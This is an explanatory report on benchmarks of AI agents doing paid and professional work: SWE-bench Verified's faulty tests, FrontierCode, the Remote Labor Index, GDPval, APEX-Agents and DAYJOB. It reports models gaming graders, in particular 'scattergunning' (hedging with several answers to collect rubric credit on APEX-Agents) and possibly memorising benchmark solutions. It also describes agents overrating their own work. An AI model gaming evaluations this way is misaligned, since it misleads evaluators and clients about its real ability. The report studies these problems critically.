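Tests can also reject code that works, as with the scikit-learn warning described earlier. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores for this reason and because models had seen some of the answers in training, as it explained in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 59.4%:

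- In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required particular details of the code that a correct solution didn't need. One task, from the code checker pylint, asks for a program to read type annotations. The tests import a function called get_annotation, a name that appears nowhere in the issue, so a working solution with a different function name fails.
- In 18.8%, the tests covered behavior that the task didn't mention. A SymPy task describes one bug, but its tests come from a pull request that fixed three.
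- The remaining 5.1% had various other faults.

These percentages don't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that a model had often failed. But 59.4% of the 138 tasks is 82, so at least 16% of the full 500 are faulty. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* earlier estimated an error rate of 5 to 10%, and now labels the benchmark "Flawed."

If models could never pass the faulty tasks, the highest possible score would be about 84%, well below the 93.9% reached by April 2026. Some models probably guessed what the tests required, but models may also have remembered the solutions. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one task from the web framework Django, the tests required a setting that wasn't requested in the issue. The model's written reasoning mentioned the setting and roughly which version of Django had introduced it.

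OpenAI also used GPT-5 to question three other models about the tasks. All three could reproduce parts of some tasks. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the issue and the human fix, including the line numbers of the change.

Faulty tests could affect METR's result, because it counted every failed patch as unacceptable. METR checked 31 failed patches, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch. Correcting for this barely changed the gap. This is compatible with OpenAI's finding, because OpenAI counted tasks whose tests *could* reject a correct solution, while METR counted cases where they had. A patch that fails an unfair test may also have faults of its own.

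METR checked only a few patches, though, and did not choose them at random. It found one case in 27, so the true rate could be as high as 19%. That would add about 12 points to the agents' corrected acceptance rate and halve the gap. The hidden tests would still be too lenient on average, but by less than METR's main figure suggests.

OpenAI first recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, where it estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken too. Some tests were too strict, and others checked so little that incomplete fixes could pass. Hua used SWE-Bench Pro scores to compare Claude models, so those models' abilities may differ by more or less than the scores indicate.

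### FrontierCode's attempt to grade for mergeability

Having maintainers review every patch is too slow for a benchmark that companies run on each new model. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark called FrontierCode that has maintainers write down their standards in advance instead. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, which had 150 tasks. More than 20 maintainers wrote tasks for projects they worked on and spent over 40 hours on each task.

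The grader runs ordinary tests to check whether the code works. If a correct solution uses different names from the ones the tests expect, an AI model can adapt the tests to fit. The grader also runs the agent's own tests on the original code, where they should fail, because a test that passes before the fix can't have detected the problem. It also checks for unnecessary changes, and an AI model judges readability and style against the maintainer's criteria.

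Some criteria are blockers, which means the maintainer would refuse to merge a patch that failed any of them. Such a patch scores zero. Any other patch's score is the weighted share of all criteria that it meets. For example, if an agent fails a blocker on two tasks and meets 90% and 80% of the criteria on two others, its average score is 42.5%, even though half of its patches would be mergeable.

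A task from a C++ project shows how strict a blocker can be. The agent had to create a function for printing warnings and use it throughout the code. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and printed the rest directly to the same place. The output was correct, but if someone later changed where the function sends its warnings, only the first line would go to the new place. Lu and colleagues count this as a failure, although hidden tests that check only the output would have passed it.

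The instructions include the project's rules for testing, formatting and style, so agents know more about what reviewers expect than they did in METR's studies. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, version 1.1 also gives an attempt a score of zero if the agent looked up the solution online.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced harder tasks in October. The reference solutions change 89% more lines than those in version 1.1, and there are 43% more blockers. The new version also puts more emphasis on thoroughness. If an issue describes a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a similar part, the agent should find and fix both.

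The best model at launch, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%, down from 54.6% on version 1.1. Gemini 4 Argon fell further, from 47.5% to 26.3%. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 49.1%, the best score in the comparison published with Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

That score is not the share of the model's patches that maintainers would merge. Because no patch can score above 100%, at least 49.1% of the patches must have cleared every blocker, and probably more did. The score also depends heavily on which tasks are included. On the first version, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks but 13.4% on the hardest 50.

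Lu and colleagues give no human score, so it's also unclear how human contributors would do. The standard may be higher than the one projects apply. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the code the project merged, partly because Cognition's reviewers found errors in the merged versions. If maintainers graded ordinary merged pull requests by these criteria, many might fail, as about a third did in METR's study. A blind review of FrontierCode patches, with human patches mixed in, would show how closely the scores match maintainers' decisions.

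## The Remote Labor Index: freelance projects done end to end

In the Remote Labor Index, an agent receives the brief for a job that a freelancer has already done, such as an animated advertisement or a floor plan, and human judges decide whether a client would accept the agent's version. People also judged agents' work in METR's study with maintainers, but the index covers a much wider range of jobs.

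The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organization, and Scale AI, which sells data and testing to AI developers, released the index in October 2025. It falls between a benchmark and a field trial because clients paid for most of the original jobs, but nobody is waiting for the agent's work or affected by its mistakes.

### How the researchers chose the projects

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) hired 358 freelancers through Upwork, an online marketplace, and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. The freelancers had worked an average of 2,341 hours on the platform. Each project consists of a brief, the input files and the deliverable, which is the set of finished files the freelancer produced.

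The researchers started with 550 projects and kept 240. Most were past Upwork jobs, but about 30 came from elsewhere on the internet, with their creators' permission, and a few were unusual jobs that the researchers sought out or commissioned.

The professionals reported that the projects took 28.9 hours and cost $633 on average. The medians are much lower, at 11.5 hours and $200, because a few very large projects raise the averages. The longest took 450 hours, and the most expensive cost $22,500.

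Upwork sorts its jobs into 64 categories, and the final projects cover 23 of them. Before buying any projects, the researchers ruled out categories of work that require a physical presence, a team or conversations with the client. They also left out work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking, and products that a judge couldn't open in a web browser, such as desktop applications. They excluded most legal work because it contained too much personal information.

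Mazeika and colleagues excluded content writing and related categories for a different reason. AI could already do many of those jobs, so they thought the categories would provide little information. Leaving them out is sensible in a test meant to track progress, but it lowers the scores. Suppose an agent completes 16% of the current projects. If writing jobs made up a tenth of the index and the agent could do 60% of them, its score would be about 20%.

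Leaving out jobs that depend on talking to a client probably has the opposite effect. The researchers also asked the freelancers for anything missing from the briefs, so that each one contained everything needed to finish the project. This removes the cases where a worker would have to ask for more information, as Reflection's filtering of coding tasks does. The automation rate is therefore not an estimate of the share of all freelance jobs that AI could do.

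### From brief to verdict

In one project, a client has an engagement ring with an emerald-cut (rectangular) stone and wants to see it with a marquise-cut stone, an oval with pointed ends. The agent gets a photo of the ring and a table of its specifications. It has to produce a new 3D model, along with photorealistic images of the ring in rose gold and yellow gold.

According to Scale AI, one of the agents tested at launch ignored the input file and submitted two new AI-generated images, which looked amateurish and showed two different rings. By July 2026, agents were submitting 3D models as well as images. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes Claude Fable 5's ring as much better than the earlier attempts. But the ring still failed, and its prongs, the small claws that hold the stone, had a simple rounded design that the Center considered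 low-effort and unprofessional.

To reach a verdict, a trained judge reads the brief, looks at the professional's deliverable and then opens the agent's files. The judge gives the agent's work one of three ratings:

1. It doesn't satisfy the brief as well as the professional's work, or is of much lower quality, so a reasonable client would not accept it.
2. It satisfies the brief as well as the professional's work, and a reasonable client would accept it.
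3. It meets the standard for a 2 and is better overall than the professional's work.

The automation rate is the share of projects rated 2 or 3. At launch, three judges rated each deliverable and the majority decided. They spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each and could stop as soon as they found a fatal flaw. The judges were supposed to forgive small faults in the agent's work if the professional's work had similar ones.

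Mazeika and colleagues report that the judges agreed 94.4% of the time, but high agreement is to be expected when almost every deliverable fails. Two judges who each passed 3% of deliverables at random would also agree about 94% of the time (0.97² + 0.03² = 0.94). We can therefore learn little from the figure about how consistently people would judge borderline work, and the researchers expect agreement to fall as agents' work gets more complex.

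The researchers' other checks are more useful. They reviewed every deliverable the judges had accepted, which should leave few false successes. Two of them also reviewed 50 random cases and found no deliverable that the judges had wrongly rejected. But with only 50 cases, the true rate of wrongful rejection could be as high as 5.8%, more than twice the best agent's score at launch.

Unlike METR's maintainers, the judges knew which deliverable was the professional's. The index also has no human baseline like METR's. It uses each professional's deliverable as the standard, and the researchers kept only projects where that deliverable was good enough. A second freelancer with one attempt and no chance to ask questions might score well below 100%.

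### The launch scores and what went wrong

None of the agents tested at launch completed more than 2.5% of the projects. The project counts below follow from the published percentages.

| Agent | Automation rate | Projects completed | Original price of those projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | 6 | $1,720 |
| Grok 4 | 2.1% | 5 | $858 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.1% | 5 | $1,280 |
| GPT-5 | 1.7% | 4 | $1,180 |
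| ChatGPT agent | 1.3% | 3 | $520 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.8% | 2 | $210 |

The agents' ranking means little, since only four projects separate first and last place. Measured by price instead of number of projects, Manus completed only 1.2% of the work, which had cost $143,991 in total, because its six successes were cheaper than average.

Mazeika and colleagues sorted the faults that judges described in about 400 evaluations. They found that 45.6% of deliverables were of poor quality, 35.7% had missing or incomplete parts, 17.6% had corrupted or unusable files, and 14.8% were inconsistent from one file to another. Many deliverables had more than one fault. One video ran for eight seconds when the client wanted eight minutes. Another deliverable showed a house whose appearance changed depending on the angle.

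The Remote Labor Index paper attributes many of these failures to agents' inability to check their own work, especially when checking means watching an animation, playing a game or looking around a 3D model. A programming agent can check its work by running tests and reading the error messages, but an agent that has made a video needs to notice that the voice sounds robotic.

The successes included sound effects for a retro video game, a pair of Halloween advertisements and some interactive charts. Scale AI concluded that agents were good at creating things from scratch but bad at complex editing and at following precise instructions with many steps. This fits the ring project, but agents also succeeded at separating a singer's voice from the accompaniment and at merging voice-overs with music, which are both editing tasks. With only 25 accepted deliverables from the six agents, it's hard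 to be confident about this pattern.

### The rise to about 16%

The best score grew slowly at first, then jumped in July 2026. These are the main steps on Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard:

| Agent | Automation rate | Projects completed |
|---|---|---|
| Manus, at launch | 2.50% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.75% | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, in Claude Cowork | 4.17% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 15 |
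| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.80% | 38 |

Newer models were not always better. Gemini 3 Pro scored only 1.25%, below several older agents.

Fable 5 has two published scores. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives the first, 16.1%, and explains that the evaluators had covered only 218 of the 240 projects before the model's suspension in June. If Fable 5 had failed all 22 of the others, its score would have been 14.6%. Both percentages fit 35 successes:

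35 / 218 = 16.1% and 35 / 240 = 14.6%

The later figure, 15.8%, fits 38 successes out of 240. Most likely, the evaluators assessed the remaining 22 projects once access returned, and Fable 5 completed three of them. Changed verdicts on earlier projects could also have contributed, since these counts are inferred from percentages. Three out of 22 is 14%, close to the rate on the first 218, as would be expected if the missing projects were spread evenly over fields and levels of difficulty, as the Chinese technology outlet Xinzhiyuan reported.

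The leaderboard scores seem to include the ten public projects, although Scale Labs states that only the other 230 count. A score of 8.33% corresponds to 20 successes out of 240, and no whole number of successes out of 230 gives that figure. Anyone can download *The RLI public set*, including the professionals' deliverables, so a model could have seen those ten projects in training. Even if Fable 5 passed all ten for that reason, it would still have completed 28 of the 230 private projects, or 12%.

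Scale Labs gives no confidence intervals. If we treat the 240 projects as a random sample of similar work, a standard formula gives intervals of about 12% to 21% for Fable 5 and 1% to 5% for Manus. The rise from Manus to Fable 5 is therefore much too large to be luck in the choice of projects, but the five-project gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 could easily be.

No higher score seems to have appeared by early December 2026. In November, Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page still described scores as in the low single digits, which had been out of date since July. Traders on the forecasting site Manifold had expected more. In February, they gave roughly a 75% chance in *What will be the best Remote Labor Index score* that the best published score would reach at least 20% by the end of the year. People have to judge every deliverable by hand, which Scale Labs acknowledges makes frequent testing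 difficult, so the lack of a newer result doesn't mean that agents have stopped improving.

### Better models or a better set-up

The agents tested in July 2026 had a much better setup than those tested at launch. The original computer-use scaffold gave an agent one hour by default. By July, according to the Center for AI Safety, each project could take up to 24 hours. Agents worked on a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional applications and could use a powerful graphics processor for jobs such as rendering video. Anthropic's models ran in Claude Code and OpenAI's in Codex, with an added tool for taking screenshots, clicking and typing.

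Because agents tend to overrate their own work, the Center also added a second agent as a critic. It opens the files, compares them with the brief and reports what a demanding client would object to. The first agent then revises its work until the critic accepts it or the budget runs out. The budget was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which costs more per token.

At launch, the agents were limited less by money than by time, a lack of suitable tools and a tendency to stop too early. The average deliverable cost only $2.34 to generate, and no agent reached the $30 limit. A critic directly addresses early stopping because it can send back unfinished work, such as an eight-second video.

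The published scores don't clearly show how much of the rise came from these changes, because they don't include an old model run in the new set-up or a new model run in the old one. They do contain some clues.

The index's developers told Brand and Burnham that they had already extended the time limit and installed more software before testing Claude Opus 4.5. The model still completed only nine projects, compared with five for Claude Sonnet 4.5 before the changes, so more time and software alone evidently didn't greatly improve the results.

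Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 both worked in Claude Code with the same tools and time limit. Fable 5 had three times the budget, but the Center chose both limits so that most projects would finish without reaching them. The increase from 8.3% for Opus 4.8 to 15.8% for Fable 5 is therefore probably due mostly to a better model. The earlier increase, from 4.2% for Opus 4.6 to 8.3% for Opus 4.8, is harder to explain because both the model and the set-up changed. The Center reports that the critic helped but doesn't say by how much.

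Better elicitation does not invalidate the newer scores, because a company that wanted an agent to do this work would also give it suitable software and have it check the result. If anything, the launch scores understated agents' abilities.

The extra effort does affect whether the agent is worth using. The median project cost $200 when a person did it, so an agent that spent $100 and failed would be a poor bargain. Mazeika and colleagues have a measure of savings, which they call autoflation:

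autoflation = 1 − (total cost using the cheapest successful method for each project) / (total cost using people)

The formula leaves out the cost of failed attempts. Suppose a client has ten projects that would cost $200 each, and an agent attempts them all for $50 each and succeeds at two. Autoflation counts $100 for those two and $1,600 for people to do the other eight. The total is $1,700 instead of $2,000, a saving of 15%. But the client also paid $400 for the eight failures, which brings the total to $2,100, and somebody still had to work out which two projects had succeeded. The client would get the 15% saving only by knowing in advance which projects suit an agent.

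### An AI judge that was too generous

Since human judging is slow and expensive, the Center for AI Safety tried to automate it. It built a judge from a frontier AI agent, which opened both deliverables in the proper applications and decided whether a client would accept the tested agent's work. The Center adjusted the judge's strictness so that its overall pass rate on four earlier agents matched the human judges' 3.3%. It then tried the judge on two models it had not used for this adjustment.

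| Model | Human judges | AI judge | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 2.9 times |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 2.3 times |

The AI judge still ranked the models in almost the right order, so it could have shown that the new models were better than the old ones. But it greatly overestimated how many of their deliverables a client would accept.

The Center's explanation is that judging a project requires the same skills as doing it. One project asks for a redesign of an apartment's bathroom, including a 3D model and photorealistic images of it. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive image made with an image generator, but its 3D model was a crude, misshapen block without textures. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D model and look at it from several angles, and today's agents are weak at operating 3D software.

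The AI critic may have made the AI judge's ratings less accurate. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 revised their work until the critic stopped finding faults, so the remaining faults would tend to be ones that an AI critic misses, and a similar AI judge would miss them too. The Center doesn't propose this explanation, but it could test it by having the judge rate work that the same models produced without a critic.

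Whatever the cause, checking an automated grader against human judgments once is not enough. The grader's scores matched human judgments when agents failed in obvious ways, but stopped matching when the agents' work began to look professional. Any benchmark that relies on an AI judge could have the same problem, and its scores would then rise faster than the quality of the work.

### Longer projects were not harder

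On programming tasks, agents usually do worse the longer a task would take a person, which is the basis for measuring their time horizons. But when the Center for AI Safety grouped the index's projects by how long the professional had taken, agents' success rates were flat or rose slightly with length.

The Center's examples suggest why. A skilled musician can transcribe a piece of music quickly, but the task is still too hard for current models. Digital art can take a person many hours, while a model can produce it in minutes. Brand and Burnham looked at the public projects and thought the long ones mostly involved a lot of fiddly detail that people need time to get right. Sixty hours of that kind of work, such as adjusting an animation, is difficult in a different way from 60 hours of tracking down a bug.

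Mixing very different kinds of work can also hide a pattern within each kind. Suppose an agent can do 5% of music transcriptions that take two hours and none that take six. It can also do 40% of web projects that take six hours and 25% of those that take 20. Longer projects are harder in both fields. But if half of the six-hour projects are transcriptions and half are web projects, the combined success rate rises from 5% at two hours to 20% at six hours and 25% at 20 hours.

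Errors in the reported hours would also make any real relationship look weaker, and the hours are missing for 16% of the projects. Even Fable 5 had only 38 successes, too few to settle the question within individual fields. The finding does show that nobody should use a time horizon measured on code to predict which freelance jobs an agent can do.

### How much remote work the index represents

The index covers only part of remote work. Brand and Burnham point out that it leans heavily toward multimedia projects, such as video, design and 3D modeling, because judges must be able to see or hear the results in a browser. AI models are generally weaker at these than at text.

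Mazeika and colleagues argue that the index's mix of projects is closer to real freelancing than that of earlier benchmarks, which consist mostly of programming, research and writing. But they acknowledge that they estimated Upwork's mix of work from the names of its categories, without considering how many jobs each contains. Actual jobs are more concentrated in software, where agents do comparatively well, so an index that matched the number of jobs in each category might give higher scores.

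The length of the projects is probably more realistic. Freelancers reported their own hours, often in round numbers, and may have misremembered or exaggerated them. But Brand and Burnham note that the hours correlate well with what the freelancers earned (0.785 on a log scale), and Mazeika and colleagues found a similar average in a random sample of 275 Upwork jobs.

Some of the agents' failures may come from their tools. Photoshop and Fusion 360, which designers commonly use, don't run on Linux, so agents had to use less capable substitutes. In the launch tests, some agents also relied on a separate video model that often garbled written text. A human designer with the same software might have struggled too. The July set-up added more applications, but they still had to run on Linux.

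The lack of contact with a client is harder to fix. A jeweler could send the customer a sketch of the ring and ask about the prongs, but the agent has to get everything right from one brief. Brand and Burnham think the tidy set of files is fairly realistic for freelancing, where a new worker knows little about the client's business. They are less sure about the judging. Mazeika and colleagues told the judges to think like a reasonable client, but someone who spends 11 minutes with a floor plan and never has to build from it may put too much weight on how it looks.

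These limits matter when people use the index to predict what will happen to jobs. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, asks in *Import AI 464* what would happen to online employment if the score reached 80%. Clark expects AI to gain economically useful skills faster than people can find new work that AI can't do. Mazeika and colleagues argue that an AI able to do all current remote work would probably be general enough to learn new jobs as they appeared.

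The index can help track the first part of Clark's prediction, the growth in what AI can do. It can't measure how quickly people find new work, because its projects are fixed and all in the past. Mazeika and colleagues also warn that even an agent with a perfect score might do worse than people at work the index excludes. Brand and Burnham expect high-scoring agents to change how freelancers work before replacing them, with freelancers spending less time making things and more time giving instructions and checking results.

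### What all-or-nothing scoring hides

A nearly correct job counts as a failure, as with the charity's donor statements. The ring with the clumsy prongs scored the same as an empty folder, even though a jeweler might fix the prongs in an hour.

Strict scoring matters more when a project has many parts, because one bad part can make the whole project fail. The apartment project requires three bathroom designs, each with several images, and six furniture layouts. It also requires plans for the lighting, electrical outlets and floor finishes, and a clean tracing of the original floor plan.

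As a rough illustration, suppose a project has ten parts, all of them must be acceptable, and the agent's chance of getting each one right doesn't depend on the others:

| Chance that each part is acceptable | Chance that all ten are |
|---|---|
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

An agent that gets 70% of the parts right has done most of the work but scores close to zero, and its score then rises steeply as the parts improve. In this example, the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% requires each part's chance of success to rise from about 69% to 83%. A fairly modest improvement in the underlying work could therefore produce a sixfold increase in the automation rate, and further modest improvements could produce more large jumps.

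Real projects are less tidy than this example. An agent that misreads the floor plan, for instance, will get every later part wrong. And if each added part were simply another chance to fail, longer projects would tend to be harder, but the Center didn't find that they were. The example still shows why a score near zero is a poor guide to how much an agent can do, or to how soon the score might rise.

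Mazeika and colleagues partly address this with a second measure. Judges compare two agents' deliverables for the same project and choose the one that is closer to being acceptable. If both are acceptable, the better one wins. The researchers turn these choices into Elo ratings, a system best known from chess:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

At launch, Manus was rated 509 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 411, a gap that implies judges would prefer Manus's work about 64% of the time. The professionals' rating is fixed at 1,000. These ratings separate the agents better than the automation rate does because every project contributes to them, including those that both agents failed.

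A rating still doesn't measure how useful the failed work is. Unlike METR's 2025 study of agents' patches, the index doesn't estimate repair time. The researchers could estimate it by giving rejected deliverables to the original freelancers and timing how long they took to finish the job. If fixing Fable 5's ring took an hour and making a new one took ten, the agent would have saved most of the labor on a project that counts as a failure.

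## Other collections of paid and professional tasks

In February 2026, the best score on the Remote Labor Index was 4%. That month, Brand and Burnham put the best score at 30% on APEX-Agents, a set of tasks for bankers, consultants and lawyers, and at 74% on GDPval, which covers 44 occupations. Their developers presented all three benchmarks as tests of economically valuable work.

Differences between models explain little of this spread. The same model, GPT-5.2, scored 71% on GDPval and 23% on APEX-Agents, though its reasoning setting was somewhat higher on GDPval. The spread must come mainly from the tasks and the grading, which also vary across three other collections: SWE-Lancer, UpBench and DAYJOB.

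### Software jobs and small jobs from Upwork

OpenAI released SWE-Lancer in February 2025. According to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a review of agent research, it contains over 1,400 software tasks from Upwork that had paid freelancers more than $1 million in total. The engineering tasks range from small bug fixes to features worth $32,000. In these, the agent writes code that must pass end-to-end tests of the whole program. In the management tasks, the agent chooses among technical proposals for a job and gets credit for matching the original hiring manager's choice.

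Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 26.2% of the engineering tasks and 44.9% of the management tasks, for notional earnings of $403,000. That total is hard to interpret because it includes credit for the management tasks, in which the agent picks a proposal that somebody else wrote. An agent could get 25% of these right by guessing if each task had four proposals. The engineering score is the better measure of what a freelancer does, but the model is from 2024.

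Upwork's own researchers built a broader collection from much simpler work. *UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) contains 322 fixed-price jobs in eight fields, including writing, translation, accounting and web development. The researchers kept only jobs whose posts and attachments contained everything a worker needed. Experienced freelancers then wrote 5 to 20 criteria for each job and marked some as critical or important. A job counts as complete only if the agent meets every critical and important criterion.

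Claude Sonnet 4 completed 39.8% of the jobs, Gemini 2.5 Pro 19.9% and GPT-5 19.6%. On the Remote Labor Index, which was released a month earlier and drew most of its projects from the same website, GPT-5 completed 1.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.8%. The same model's scores can therefore differ by more than ten times between two sets of paid work taken largely from one marketplace.

UpBench's jobs are smaller, and its criteria are more forgiving about quality. The freelancers were told to write criteria that anyone could check in a minute or two and to avoid subjective terms such as "professional," so an ugly report could pass if it had all the required sections. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that real clients also care about taste and polish, which agents' work often lacked on the Remote Labor Index.

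UpBench also lets agents retry failed jobs using the freelancer's comments, as a human freelancer would after a client asks for changes. This raised Claude Sonnet 4's completion rate from 39.8% to 51.2% and GPT-5's from 19.6% to 33.5%. But the researchers never gave agents a second attempt without comments, so some of the gain may come simply from trying twice. Extra attempts can make a large difference even without comments. On APEX-Agents, GPT-5.2 succeeded in 23% of its attempts, but it solved 40% of the tasks at least once in eight attempts.

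To work out when feedback is worth paying for, Yi and colleagues compare its cost with the extra successes it brings:

V* = (cost with feedback − cost without) / (success rate with feedback − success rate without)

V* is the minimum value a job must have for expert feedback to be worth its cost. Suppose the feedback costs $12. Claude Sonnet 4's success rate is 39.8% without feedback and 51.2% with it, so V* is 12 / (0.512 − 0.398), or about $105, and it would make sense to skip the expert on a $50 job. Like the Remote Labor Index's measure of savings, the formula leaves out the work of checking which jobs succeeded. The expert's review would also do that checking.

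### GDPval: office work compared blind

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) draws its tasks from large sectors of the US economy rather than from a marketplace. It covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and, within each, the mostly digital occupations with the highest total pay. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment company prepares a spreadsheet with a price quote for a prospective client. In another, a supervisor at a private investigation firm combines two field reports into a single report about an insurance claim. The average task takes a professional about seven hours.

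For GDPval's 220 public tasks, another professional in the same occupation compared the AI's deliverable with a human one, with neither labeled. Each comparison took over an hour, while Remote Labor Index judges spent 11 minutes on a project. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% (60% wins and 14% ties). Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, also runs models on GDPval's tasks, according to its *APEX-Agents-AA Benchmark* page. It rates those models only against each other, so its results can't update the 74% figure.

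If two equally good professionals did every task and graders called 14% of the comparisons ties, each professional would win 43% of them and win or tie 57%. GPT-5.2 Pro won or tied 74%, well above that level. This rate compares its deliverables with those of human professionals, and doesn't measure how many were good enough to use. A deliverable can win despite a serious error if the human's is worse, or lose and still be acceptable.

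The graders' preferences also partly reflected taste, since they agreed with each other only 71% of the time. They may sometimes have recognized the AI, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Presentation also affected their choices. When the researchers told GPT-5 to check its work carefully, including by looking at images of the finished pages, its win rate rose by five percentage points.

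GDPval probably differs most from ordinary work in its prompts, which contain the full context of each task. The professional who wrote the prompt had already done part of the job by deciding what was needed. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that working out this context often takes effort in real life, and the models did worse in an experiment that gave them less of it. GDPval also leaves out tasks that depend on communication with other people, proprietary software or extensive unwritten knowledge.

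About 5% of the tasks have also become easier over time, according to Brand and Burnham. One requires an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, written as if that period were still in the future, but a model with web access can now look up what happened.

### APEX-Agents: finding the right file

Mercor, a company that recruits experts to create tests and training data for AI, took the opposite approach and supplied a lot of context. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company put professionals into teams that acted out a client project for 5 to 10 days, with one expert playing the customer. The teams' emails, chat messages, spreadsheets and presentations became 33 simulated offices with an average of 166 files each.

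The professionals then wrote 480 tasks for these offices. In one, the agent has to find a company's share price in a valuation model and its earnings in a particular set of accounts, then report the price-to-earnings ratio. About 88% of the tasks require only a message, not a file.

An AI model grades each answer against a rubric of about four criteria on average, and the agent must meet all of them to pass. In January 2026, Gemini 3 Flash had the top score, 24.0%. It met an average of 39.5% of the criteria, so it had often completed part of a task it failed.

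The low scores were partly intentional. The experts could try draft tasks on leading agents and then make the tasks harder. A collection built this way will start with low scores even if much of the profession's work is easy.

An older Mercor benchmark gives some idea of how much the simulated office matters. In *The AI Productivity Index*, Bencheck, Vidgen and colleagues (2025) tested models on cases from banking, consulting, law and medicine. GPT-5 scored 67.0% on that test and 18.3% on APEX-Agents. Some of this gap may come from partial credit on the older test, but GPT-5 met only 32.9% of the criteria on APEX-Agents, so even with partial credit it would have scored about half as high as on the older test.

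Scores then rose quickly. Mercor's *Opus 5 tops the APEX-Agents leaderboard* reports 43.5% for Claude Opus 5, and its *Gemini 3.5 Flash tops all APEX-Agents leaderboards* reports 49.6% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. In early July, however, the company discovered that some models were raising their scores by hedging, which *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) calls "scattergunning." The rubrics checked only whether an answer included the correct information, so a model could calculate a company's value in three ways, report all three figures and get full credit if one was right, even though a client would have to guess which one to use.

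Version 1.1, released in September, gives no credit for a criterion that a model meets by hedging, which lowered some older models' scores by more than 20%. Mercor also cut the benchmark to 240 tasks and made sure that each had one correct answer that an agent could find in the files. These clarifications raised scores overall, and Claude Fable 5.1 now leads with 68.6%. The rise from 30% in February therefore reflects both better models and a fairer test, and the published scores don't show how much each contributed. In late November, Qwen4 Max had the top score in Artificial Analysis' own version, 59.1%.

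The new version also shows that an agent's habits affect its results. Every model was told that the office's messages might contain useful information. Gemini 3.8 Flash searched them in 93.1% of its runs, while Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in only about 15%. On the same tasks, Kimi K3's success rate was 29.7 points higher when it searched the messages than when it didn't. Some failures that look like a lack of professional skill may therefore come from not searching the messages.

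### DAYJOB: short requests with hidden problems

*DAYJOB* (Finley, Panavas and colleagues, 2026), the newest of these collections, comes from the data company Surge AI and contains 50 healthcare and 80 finance tasks written by professionals in those fields. Its prompts leave out most of the help that GDPval's provide. A healthcare request averages 49 words and comes with 20 files, while the average GDPval request has 337 words and about one file. The agent has to work out from the files what its role is, what the person wants and whether the request makes sense.

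In one finance task, a colleague is about to send a new client the first reports on its fund and asks whether there is any reason to hold them. In the files, someone has entered a share price quoted in South African cents as if it were in rand, so a holding worth about $260,000 appears to be worth $26 million. GPT-5.6 Sol found two much smaller pricing errors and recommended holding the reports, but it missed this one and reported that there was no other reason to hold them.

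A healthcare task describes a patient with "textbook Bell's Palsy," a usually harmless weakness of the face. The chart also records neck pain and slightly slurred speech, which could be signs of a torn artery. In its reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol noted that the neck pain might have this cause, but wrote, "I shouldn't question the diagnosis unless necessary," and concluded that sending the patient home was reasonable.

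Each task has around 50 criteria, and an attempt passes only if it meets every one. An AI judge opens the agent's files, recalculates figures and decides whether each criterion is met. In September 2026, the best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 24.7% of its healthcare attempts and 23.9% of its finance attempts. The median scores among the 30 systems tested were 0.6% in healthcare and 2.5% in finance.

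Those scores depend heavily on the rule that an attempt must meet every criterion to pass. If an agent had a 97% chance of meeting each of 50 criteria, independently of the others, it would pass 22% of the time. With four criteria, the usual number on APEX-Agents, it would pass 89% of the time. When Finley and colleagues counted attempts that met at least 90% of the criteria, Claude Opus 5.5's scores rose to 62.4% and 58.3%.

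A lower threshold isn't necessarily fairer, because every criterion counts equally. In the fund task, an agent could find the $26 million error but advise sending the reports once someone confirms the currency of the price, instead of waiting for the correction. It could fail only that one of the 20 criteria and still clear a 90% threshold. But the strict rule may be a higher standard than employers use. Finley and colleagues report no score for human professionals, who might also miss one point in fifty. METR's maintainers turned down about a third of even the human patches.

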